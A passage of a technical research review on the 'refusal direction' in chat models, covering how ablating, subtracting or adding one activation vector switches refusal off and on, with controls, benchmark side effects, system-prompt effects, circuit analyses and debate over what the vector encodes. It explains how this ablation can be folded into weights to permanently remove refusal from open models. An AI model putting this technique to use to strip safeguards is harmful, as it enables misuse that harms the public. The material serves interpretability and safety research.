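| Direction ablated | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| Vector subtracted at one layer | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.441 |

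With 100 prompts, the standard error of a score is at most 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a fall from 95% to 1%. The last column measures how badly the altered model predicts the original model's replies to harmless instructions. Subtracting the vector removed refusal as effectively as ablation did but disturbed harmless replies much more, probably because subtraction also lowers the already low projections of harmless prompts.

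Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous, and declined to list verbs in the present continuous, saying this would be "illegal and unethical". The vector therefore changed the content of the reply as well as its opening words. After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so ablation does not work by blocking those words.

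Ablating the direction at every layer is mathematically equivalent to making a fixed change to the model's weights. Anyone who can download a model could therefore make the loss of refusal permanent, so developers cannot rely on refusal training alone to prevent misuse of openly released models.

### Side effects on other abilities

To check that ablation had not simply damaged the models, Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks before and after the change. The table summarises four of them across all 13 models, in percentage points of accuracy:

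| Benchmark | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC (school science) | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

Most changes on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. Without it, the average change on GSM8K would be −0.3. These benchmarks ran without the chat template, so they provide little evidence about subtler changes in conversation.

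TruthfulQA is the only one of the four benchmarks on which every model got worse. One of its questions asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the altered model suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as avoiding panic. Correcting a false premise resembles refusing a request, so the example fits the idea that the loss of refusal itself causes part of the drop in scores.

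*SteeringSafety*, a later study, found that suppressing refusal also made models more sycophantic and more inclined to encourage users to keep chatting. Of the areas it measured, only GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was unaffected.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested moral judgement on 48 forced-choice scenarios. Ablating the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy from 75% to 60%, whereas ablating random directions left it at about 75%. Half-strength ablation lowered accuracy by 8 points while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests, so refusing less cannot alone explain the drop in this model. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear change in moral judgement.

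### Necessity and sufficiency

The claim that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal needs qualification. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution" and steering suggests sufficiency "in a context". A direction may be necessary for refusing plain harmful requests in English but not for refusing other harmful requests. Adding a vector may also bypass the computation that normally produces it.

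A fire alarm illustrates the difference. Disconnecting its battery silences it, and pressing the test button sets it off, but neither experiment shows how it detects smoke.

Even passing both tests does not make a direction the only one that the model uses. Suppose a model refuses whenever its projections onto two perpendicular directions, $a$ and $b$, add up to more than 4. Harmful prompts project to 3 on each, and harmless prompts to 0:

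| Prompt and intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none | 3 | 3 | 6 | Refuses |
| Harmful, $a$ ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 | Complies |
| Harmful, $b$ ablated | 3 | 0 | 3 | Complies |
| Harmless, 5 added to $a$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmless, 5 added to $b$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | Refuses |

Each direction counts as necessary and sufficient in these experiments, even though the model normally relies on both. The pushes of 5 are also larger than any natural value in this example, so addition shows how the model responds to an unusual input. Joad and colleagues therefore say they use such interventions to test whether a direction is relevant, not to establish that it causally mediates refusal.

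The 13-model experiment supports the conclusion that one vector is enough to switch refusal off and on in these models. It is weaker evidence about what determines whether the unaltered models refuse.

### Random directions as a control

Any large enough disturbance might make a model comply. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to as much as 27%. The later version of the paper reports an increase of 1–13%. That is far smaller than the effect of ablating a refusal direction in most models, but it is large enough to make a small effect meaningless without a control.

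The usual control is a random direction with the same norm as the tested one. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B with this control and set the success criteria in advance. Ablation had to lower the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points, and by at least 25 points more than the control did. The addition test used the same margins.

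| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal rate | No intervention | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, ablation | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts, addition | 16% | 84% | 9% |

A repeat with newly sampled prompts gave similar results.

When random vectors are added as a control, their length matters. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, random vectors had no effect at moderate strengths, but when the added vector was longer than the activation itself, one of three turned about half of the refusals into wrong answers. Rotation also needs a control. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations in a plane spanned by two random directions, which had little or no effect in five of six models.

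For ablation, matching the length accomplishes nothing, because ablation uses only the direction. What matters is how much of the activation it removes. For a random unit vector $\hat{u}$ and an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, the average squared projection is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{u} \cdot x)^2\big] = \frac{\|x\|^2}{d}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per activation, so the component along a random direction is typically 1/64, or 1.6%, of the activation's length. In that model, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* measured an average cosine of about 0.34 between the refusal direction and the activations of a reference set of harmful prompts. Ablating the refusal direction therefore removes a component about 20 times longer than the control, which ablates a random direction. The control shows that editing the residual stream is not enough by itself to stop refusal, but it doesn't show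 whether removing some other large component would also stop it.

Ablating a random direction can still visibly change a model's replies. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied derailed replies rather than refusal. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies but didn't remove the behaviour. Ablating the fitted direction reduced the number of derailed replies from 21 to 9.

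A stricter control compares the direction with other meaningful directions, not just random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards particular tasks with vectors of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and no comparison vector exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three structured comparison vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67. Comparing the intended vector only with the random one would have made the Qwen result look specific to the task.

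As a comparison, Reblitz-Richardson ablated a direction for the assistant's persona in OLMo-3. This changed whether the model refused for only one of 100 harmful requests.

### Checks on coherence, specificity and the baseline

Reblitz-Richardson found that gibberish could be mistaken for compliance in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Ablating one candidate direction removed 88% of refusals, but only because the output became incoherent. Ablating the other two turned 4% and 0% of refusals into coherent compliance.

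Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, build coherence into the score. For ablation it is

$$S_{\text{abl}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - M_i)\,Q_i$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if reply $i$ is a refusal and $Q_i$ is 1 if it is coherent, and both are 0 otherwise. Gibberish has $M_i = 0$ and $Q_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to the score. The score for addition replaces $1 - M_i$ with $M_i$.

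A model can lose knowledge or skill and still write coherent text, so a capability check is also needed. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* includes a narrow one. Removing the refusal direction left the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions almost unchanged, so the direction does not seem to carry the information the model uses to choose an answer.

The test also requires a model that refuses harmful prompts often enough before any intervention. Leung first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40% of them. This was below the 50% minimum set in advance, so Leung drew no conclusion about whether that model has a refusal direction.

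### Errors in judging replies

The refusal score and the safety score can disagree. Arditi and colleagues give examples from models whose refusal direction they had removed:

- When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B explained that it is round. The reply is neither a refusal nor harmful.
- In response to a request for a bomb tutorial, Gemma 7B gave what looks like a recipe for a bath bomb. Llama Guard 2 classified the reply as safe, and it contained no refusal phrase.
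- Qwen 72B opened with a refusal phrase and then gave a harmful answer anyway. Phrase matching counts this as a refusal.

In the first two cases, the refusal score overstates how many harmful answers the model gives, and in the third it understates the number. The score also depends on which phrases are used. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases instead of 12 and reports every result under both phrase matching and a language-model judge, to check that its conclusions hold with either method.

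Language-model judges make their own errors. Bosco and Srinivasan had two people label 300 replies without knowing which model or intervention had produced them. For 89% of replies, the raters agreed on whether the model had helped with the harmful request. The judge used in the study counted five replies as compliant that both raters considered safe, and made no errors in the other direction, so the study's attack success rates are slightly too high. Another judge, ShieldGemma-9B, missed ten replies that the raters called compliant.

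*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier work in which safety classifiers misclassified answers that sounded harmful but were deliberately wrong. A high attack success rate therefore shows that a model has stopped refusing, but not that its answers are useful.

These errors are too small to explain the largest effects.

### The effect of the system prompt

The most important exception in the original study concerns the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues tested the altered Llama 2 and Qwen models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt:

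| Model | Attack success with system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The wording does not fully explain the gap, since giving Llama 2's prompt to the altered Qwen 7B lowered attack success only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 system prompts, the rate averaged 30.0% in Llama 2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% in Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may be more responsive to instructions in the system prompt.

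The result limits the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. The direction was absent in both conditions, so Llama 2 must have some other way to avoid harmful answers when its system prompt includes instructions to do so. A low attack success rate can reflect evasive replies as well as refusals. The direction was computed using templates without a system prompt, which may be why it doesn't capture this other mechanism.

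Newer models may differ. When Wang and colleagues paired harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful, ablating one direction still suppressed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Instructions to refuse every request were much harder to override, as were some refusals unrelated to safety.

### Replications in newer models

The basic result holds in many but not all models released since 2024. Siu and colleagues used ablation to suppress refusal in Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-2-2B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-3.2. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that removing and adding the direction both had effects of the expected sign in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

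Other studies found larger differences between models. Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal of harmful requests before and after ablation. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an informal study of seven small models, measured the highest compliance rate achieved by ablating a single direction.

| Model | Result of ablation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Refusal fell from 57.5% to 0% | Reblitz-Richardson |
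| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal fell from 100% to 0% | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal fell from 90% to 47.5% | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 80% compliance | *Refusal Structure Across Models* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | About 96% compliance | *Refusal Structure Across Models* |
| Phi-3-mini | About 39% compliance | *Refusal Structure Across Models* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | About 21% compliance | *Refusal Structure Across Models* |
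| Llama-3.2-3B | About 15% compliance | *Refusal Structure Across Models* |

The two results for Llama-3.1-8B probably differ because the ablations covered different layers. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the direction at only one layer, which allows later layers to write it back. Wang and colleagues ablated across the middle third of the model and found that one direction was enough.

The form of the ablation can matter even with the same direction. In OLMo-3, another version of the one-layer edit did not remove refusal. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 from refusal to compliance, while five random directions changed none. The direction clearly affects the decision in this model, but setting its projection to zero does not always favour compliance. This may be because the projection is not normally zero for harmless prompts, which is the problem affine editing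 addresses.

The results for the small Llama models are harder to explain. Ablation left most of their refusals in place, yet *What Drives Representation Steering?* bypassed refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by subtracting a vector. The earlier example with two directions shows how both can be true. If harmful prompts projected to 5 on $b$ instead of 3, ablating $a$ would leave a sum of 5 and the model would still refuse. Subtracting 6 from $a$ would reduce the sum from 8 to 2, and the model would comply. Subtraction can outweigh contributions from other directions that ablation leaves in place, so successful subtraction is not evidence that the direction is necessary.

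Reasoning models are another exception. No single direction worked in GPT-OSS-20B, and *Beyond a Single Direction* found that the written chain of thought interferes with steering. Among models without a written chain of thought, newer ones are not always more resistant. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open models with their predecessors and found that clearly more refusal survived abliteration in the newer OLMo model, but slightly less in the newer Mistral one.

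## Which components write and use the direction

Ablation and steering usually edit the residual stream as a whole, so they don't show which parts of a model write the refusal direction into the stream or which later parts respond to it.

### Splitting the direction into contributions

Because the stream is a running sum, the mean difference is too, with one term for the embedding and one for each earlier attention or MLP block. Let $r_c$ be the average output of component $c$ on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. Then $r = \sum_c r_c$, and the share of $r$ that comes from component $c$ is

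$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

The shares add up to 1. Suppose the toy direction $(3, 4, 0)$ comes from four blocks:

| Component | Mean difference in its output | Share of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| First attention block | $(2, 3, 1)$ | 0.72 |
| First MLP | $(2, 0, -1)$ | 0.24 |
| Second attention block | $(0, 2, 0)$ | 0.32 |
| Second MLP | $(-1, -1, 0)$ | −0.28 |
| Sum | $(3, 4, 0)$ | 1.00 |

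The second MLP writes against the refusal direction. The embedding contributes nothing, because the template token is the same in every prompt.

Each attention block adds up the outputs of several parallel heads, so the same calculation works for single heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* ranks heads by their contribution to a direction specific to knowledge refusals. Ablating the top ten heads shrank the projection onto that direction much more than ablating random heads did. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that some heads in reasoning models push harmful prompts towards refusal, while others push them away from it.

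These shares count only what a component writes directly. An early head could write nothing along $r$ and still supply information that a later block turns into refusal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) addresses part of this problem by working backwards. If a head multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, then $(Wx) \cdot r = x \cdot (W^\top r)$, so $W^\top r$ is the input direction that the head converts into refusal. Summing these directions over heads gives an estimate of the refusal direction one layer earlier. The calculation covers only attention heads and treats their attention patterns as fixed.

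### A minority of components reproduces the effect

The October 2026 sparsity study by Siu and colleagues tested how many components a steering experiment needs to edit. They ablated the direction from the output of each earlier block before it joined the stream, rather than from the stream itself. They started with all the blocks and dropped them from the edit one at a time. They first dropped blocks that made little difference to the projection, then those that made little difference to attack success. They stopped when dropping any other block would lower attack success by more than five percentage points.

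| Model | Components kept | Share of the full steering effect | Attack success when editing only the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 of 35 | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 91% | 34.6% |

The last column shows the results of the more informative test, which is editing the discarded components. They outnumber the kept ones in every model, yet editing them has little effect in Gemma and Phi. In Qwen, editing them still produces a fair number of harmful answers, so refusal is more spread out across components in that model.

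The kept sets are sufficient but not unique. At the start of the second stage, dropping any single component had little effect because the others made up for it. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random, 8 to 12 components always survived, and attack success varied by at most 2.8 points. They also report that attack success stays within about five points whatever the thresholds, but in their own table, loosening the first threshold from 95% to 90% lowered it by 13 to 20 points in three of the four models.

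Attention blocks made the largest single contributions to the direction in all four models, although most of the kept components are MLPs. The MLPs tended to write along the direction on both harmful and harmless prompts, whereas several attention blocks did so mainly on harmful ones. Attention therefore supplies most of the contrast between the two kinds of prompt. The MLPs' contribution is closer to constant, which may be one reason why harmless prompts do not project to zero.

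The kept components account for only 50–63% of the direction itself. The rest comes from many small contributions, so the single direction does not come from a single source.

Editing fewer components can also do less damage. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the direction from every earlier block lowered accuracy by 22 points on MMLU and 28 on GSM8K. The sparse edit, which also left about half of the vector's entries unchanged, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on each. In the other three models, both versions did little damage.

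### Patching steered activations into an unsteered run

*What Drives Representation Steering?* looks at the other half of the problem, which is how later components turn an added vector into a different reply. It uses activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. The models are Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. The method works as follows:

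1. Generate a reply with steering, then feed that same reply through the model both with and without steering.
2. Find the positions where the two runs predict different next tokens. At each one, compute $m$, the score of the steered run's token minus the score of the unsteered run's token.
3. Take one connection between two components, such as the link from an MLP to a later head. Give it its steered value in the unsteered run and record how much $m$ rises.

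Gemma has 8,790 such connections from the steering layer onwards, and Qwen has 195,865. Testing each one separately would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effect of a connection from $u$ to $v$ with gradients:

$$\text{effect} \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}}) \cdot \overline{\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}}$$

The bar denotes an average over ten steering strengths between zero and full. The connections with the largest effects form a circuit $C$. To test it, the researchers steer the model while holding every connection outside $C$ at its unsteered value:

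$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{no steering})}{m(\text{full steering}) - m(\text{no steering})}$$

If $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with it and 4.5 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 0.85. Circuits with 8% to 11% of the connections reached 0.85 in the three models. The remaining connections had a faithfulness near zero.

The researchers then trained two more vectors for Gemma and Llama at the same layer as the mean-difference vector. They trained one to raise the probability of the desired replies and the other to favour desired replies over undesired ones. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

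Vectors that point in quite different directions can act through the same later components. This makes the low cosines between refusal directions less of a problem for the original claim, but it also suggests that the single thing may be the pathway rather than the vector. The three vectors were not fully independent, though, because the mean difference was used to steer the model into compliant replies, and these formed part of the training data for the other two.

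### What heads copy and where they look

An attention head does two things. It decides how much to look at each earlier token, and it copies information from those tokens. Its output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{Norm}(x_j)$$

The attention scores $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. The fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. Steering could change either part, so the researchers blocked its influence on one part at a time. They measured the loss both for stopping refusal of harmful prompts and for causing refusal of harmless ones:

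| Influence of steering that they blocked | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| On attention scores | 8.83 |
| On copied information, in total | 64.00 |
| On copied information, direct part only | 47.00 |
| On MLPs, direct part only | 45.17 |

The loss in the first row is small partly because the researchers add the same vector $s$ at every token. The attention scores add up to 1, so apart from normalisation, a head copies the same $W_{OV}\,s$ whichever tokens it attends to. The effect of a vector added at just one token would depend much more on the scores.

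Normal refusal probably depends more on attention heads than steered refusal does, because attention has to carry information from the request to the post-instruction tokens, a step that steering seems to skip. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that focus on an empty reasoning span when the prompt is harmful, and intervening on them confirmed that they support refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix draws attention away from the request.

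The heads sometimes copy information that can be read as words. Multiplying the steering vector by a head's matrix gives a new vector, and the model's final matrix shows which words that vector favours. For one head in Gemma, these words included "forbidding" and "prohibition", even with a trained steering vector that favoured only unrelated fragments when the final matrix was applied to it directly. The paper's figures show hand-picked words from the top 20, and the full lists are noisier.

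The study's largest gap is that it does not examine what the MLPs compute from the vector. About half of the strongest connections lead into the MLPs, and blocking the vector's direct effect on them reduces its overall effect almost as much as blocking its direct effect on copied information.

### How many entries of the vector matter

Siu and colleagues also restricted ablation to the largest entries of the direction. About half of the entries make up 95% of its squared length, and keeping only those preserved 97% to 101% of the effect. They conclude that refusal is partly aligned with the individual axes of the residual stream, which would be surprising in a space with no privileged basis.

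The evidence for this is weak. In a vector of random, normally distributed numbers, about 55% of the entries make up 95% of the squared length. The refusal directions needed 51% to 54% of their entries to reach the same share, so they are hardly more concentrated than a random vector. As a control, Siu and colleagues rotated the direction at random before selecting entries, and the effect fell to between 1% and 11%. But they did not rotate the activations to match, so the rotated vector was a random direction, which should have little effect even with all its entries.

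*What Drives Representation Steering?* selects entries by how strongly they affect the output rather than by size. Setting about 85% of the entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama preserved most of the steering effect. The Llama results for the mean-difference vector, which has 3,072 entries, show that the two uses of a vector can come apart:

| Entries kept (Llama 3.2 3B) | Harmful prompts answered, vector subtracted | Harmless prompts answered, vector added |
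|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 3% |
| About 4% | 83% | 4% |
| 9 entries | 83% | 96% |

Nine entries of the vector were enough to stop refusal but not to cause it. A vector that does both may therefore do each for a different reason. The sparse vectors were also no more precise than the full vector. Perplexity on general text rose from 12.0 without steering to 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 with nine entries.

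### Models without standard attention

Some language models replace attention with a hidden state that each layer updates with every token. Falcon-Mamba does this with state-space layers, RWKV-6 uses another kind of recurrence, and Zamba2 mixes state-space layers with attention. All three add each block's output to a residual stream, so researchers can read a direction either from that output, which Bosco and Srinivasan call the write site, or from the accumulated stream.

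Bosco and Srinivasan tested the difference with a jailbreak that succeeded 98% of the time in both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral-7B, an ordinary transformer. They added a refusal direction to restore refusal and kept the size of the push constant within each model:

| Direction read from | Added at | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
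| Write site | Stream | 6% | 23% |
| Stream | Stream | 100% | 48% |

The results depended heavily on where they read the vector and little on where they added it. Falcon-Mamba scored 100% because its text broke down into repetition, which the judge counted as compliance, not because it gave harmful answers.

This may be because the residual stream mixes refusal with everything else that earlier layers wrote to it. In Mistral, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the direction for a role-play persona when both were read from the stream, and −0.11 when both were read from the attention output. A direction read from Mistral's MLP output also restored refusal, so the direction does not have to come from attention.

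Whether directions read from the residual stream fail depends on how strongly they are applied. In Llama-3.1-8B, a push of 5% of the activation's length cut attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and kept the text coherent, but a push of 15% left no coherent replies. Arditi and colleagues also controlled refusal in 13 transformers with directions read from the stream. It seems that reading a direction at the write site widens the range of strengths that work but isn't the only way to find a working direction.

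The RWKV-6 result is harder to interpret. Adding the stream's direction at four times the activation's own length left attack success at exactly 47.5%, and so did a random direction. Later blocks normalise their input, so such a large push should have changed the text drastically. The edit may not have reached them. At one of the model's write sites, a push of a quarter of the output's length lowered attack success to 17.5%, whereas a random direction raised it to 82.5%. (These tests used 40 prompts.)

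Falcon-Mamba also illustrates that detecting a signal in a component doesn't show that the component causes it. A linear classifier could detect harmful requests from the step size, which controls how much each token changes the hidden state. Yet when Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant, the model refused 96% of harmful prompts, compared with 92% before, and the classifier could still detect harm in the block's output.

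## What the direction represents

Experiments can show that a vector switches refusal on and off without showing what the vector stands for. The mean difference between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones could encode harm, the decision to decline, or just a tendency to start with "I'm sorry". These readings lead to different predictions:

| Reading | The projection should depend on | Adding the direction should |
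|---|---|---|
| Harm | Whether the request is harmful, even if the model answers it | Make the model judge harmless requests to be harmful |
| Decision to decline | Whether the model refuses | Make the model decline without changing its judgement of harm |
| Opening words | How likely the stock phrases are | Promote those words even where they do not amount to a refusal |

### Two token positions

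In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last post-instruction token, just before the reply, in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. Both positions can reflect the whole request, but the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed the post-instruction tokens, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

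They sorted plain requests, without jailbreaks, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered served as reference groups. If $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations of these two groups, the score

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_H) - \cos(x, \mu_B)$$

is positive when an activation $x$ lies closer to the refused harmful group. The other two groups are the models' mistakes. They are the informative ones, because harm and refusal come apart in them:

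| Prompt group | At the last instruction token, closer to | At the last post-instruction token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

At the end of the instruction, activations cluster by harmfulness, and just before the reply they cluster by whether the model refuses. Of the nearby positions Zhao and colleagues checked, the last instruction token was the only one where activations for both refused harmless instructions and accepted harmful ones clustered by harmfulness in every model.

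The paper also gives another possible explanation for the right-hand column. By the last token, the model may have misjudged whether the request is harmful. The activations would then still cluster by harmfulness, but according to the model's mistaken judgment.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison on 15 models, using the fact that different models refuse different prompts. For models A and B, they take only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that A's score is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and define

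$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

A score that depended only on the request would rank these prompts the same way in both models. It would be correct for A exactly as often as it was incorrect for B, so $\Pi$ would be 0. The median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last post-instruction token. For comparison, the model's probability of opening with a refusal word had a $\Pi$ of 0.45.

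This confirms the difference between the positions in many more models, but it can't rule out the misjudgement explanation, since models could misjudge different prompts. In roughly the first 40% of layers, however, the last post-instruction token reflected the model's own behaviour as little as the instruction token did.

### How separate the directions are

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But both directions are differences in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, so the low similarity could come from the change of token rather than a difference in meaning.

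In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against that. They computed a second, reply-side pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. In this pair, the refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts, and the harmfulness direction contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones. In late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt-side and reply-side directions for the same concept stayed aligned, while directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles. They found this structure in five model families.

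The distinction between harmfulness and refusal largely disappears in the middle layers. The cosine similarity between the prompt-side harmfulness and refusal directions peaked around layer 12, where all four directions lay close to a single axis. Arditi and colleagues also took their refusal vector for Llama-3 8B, a closely related model, from layer 12. That vector may well mix harmfulness and refusal, even though the two are distinct in later layers.

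### The reply inversion task

Steering a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse, so refusal rates cannot show which direction encodes harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm requires an affirmative answer. The prompt describes what a user wants to do and asks whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They give two examples:

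| The user wants to | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" (added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" (added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction reversed the model's answer for harmless requests, while adding the refusal direction generally did not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

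The bomb example is better evidence against the harm reading. If the refusal direction encoded harm, adding it should reinforce "Certainly", but the answer changed to "No". It also shows a weakness in the cake test. If the vector pushes towards "No" by itself, it could hide a change in judgement, because the answer would stay the same.

Replication has been mixed. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, with vectors of matched length and a random control, the direction reversed no answers and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is much less consistent than the clustering evidence.

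### Declining or saying "No"

Zhao and colleagues posted a summary of the work on a forum, where a reader objected that "No" is not a refusal in this task, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. On this view, the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal, which casts doubt on whether it controls refusal.

The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes the vector's effect, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. They suspect that training teaches models to refuse with certain words, and that the direction mostly promotes those words. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The researchers expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

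That reply favours the opening-words reading, but a strict version of it conflicts with two earlier results: Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence after ablation, and steered Gemma 7B went on to explain why yoga is dangerous. (The Gemma reply is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that has already written "I cannot" will tend to continue with a reason.)

A general tendency to respond negatively would fit all of these observations. It would produce "No" when the prompt asks a yes-or-no question and a refusal when the prompt asks for help. To separate this tendency from a decision to decline, researchers would need a task in which the model declines by answering "Yes".

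### What refusal responds to

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ more between risk categories than refusal directions do. This suggests that the refusal direction does not encode harm, since it would then vary with the type of harm about as much as the harmfulness direction does. The difference makes sense if many kinds of harm lead to one kind of reply. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) also found many directions for specific kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, though it identified a dominant direction among them.

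Refusal has to depend on some representation of the request. Reblitz-Richardson studied which one in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. The experiment copied one request's activations into the run on the other, but only along directions that separate moral from neutral text, and measured how much of the effect of a full swap this reproduced. With 16 such directions, it reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harmfulness direction reproduced more of the effect on refusal, 33%.

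In OLMo-3, refusal seems to depend on harm and on little other moral content, although with so few pairs the gap between judgement and refusal could be due to chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so its refusals draw on broader moral content than OLMo-3's do. That could explain why ablating its refusal direction also impaired its moral judgement.

OLMo's developers published checkpoints from before and after safety training. Between the base and finished models, the refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, while the moral directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.76. Safety training therefore appears to have created most of the refusal direction rather than reusing an existing representation of harm.

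### The argument that the direction tracks grammar

An informal forum study argues that the refusal direction does not track danger at all. It tested nine models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, on 20 sets of four sentences. Each set combines harmful and harmless content (a bomb or a candle, for example) with two grammatical forms (a request for a tutorial or a statement of fact). Measured by partial $\eta^2$, which runs from 0 to 1, the average effect on the projection across models was 0.64 for grammatical form and 0.08 for content. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version projected further along the direction than the harmful one.

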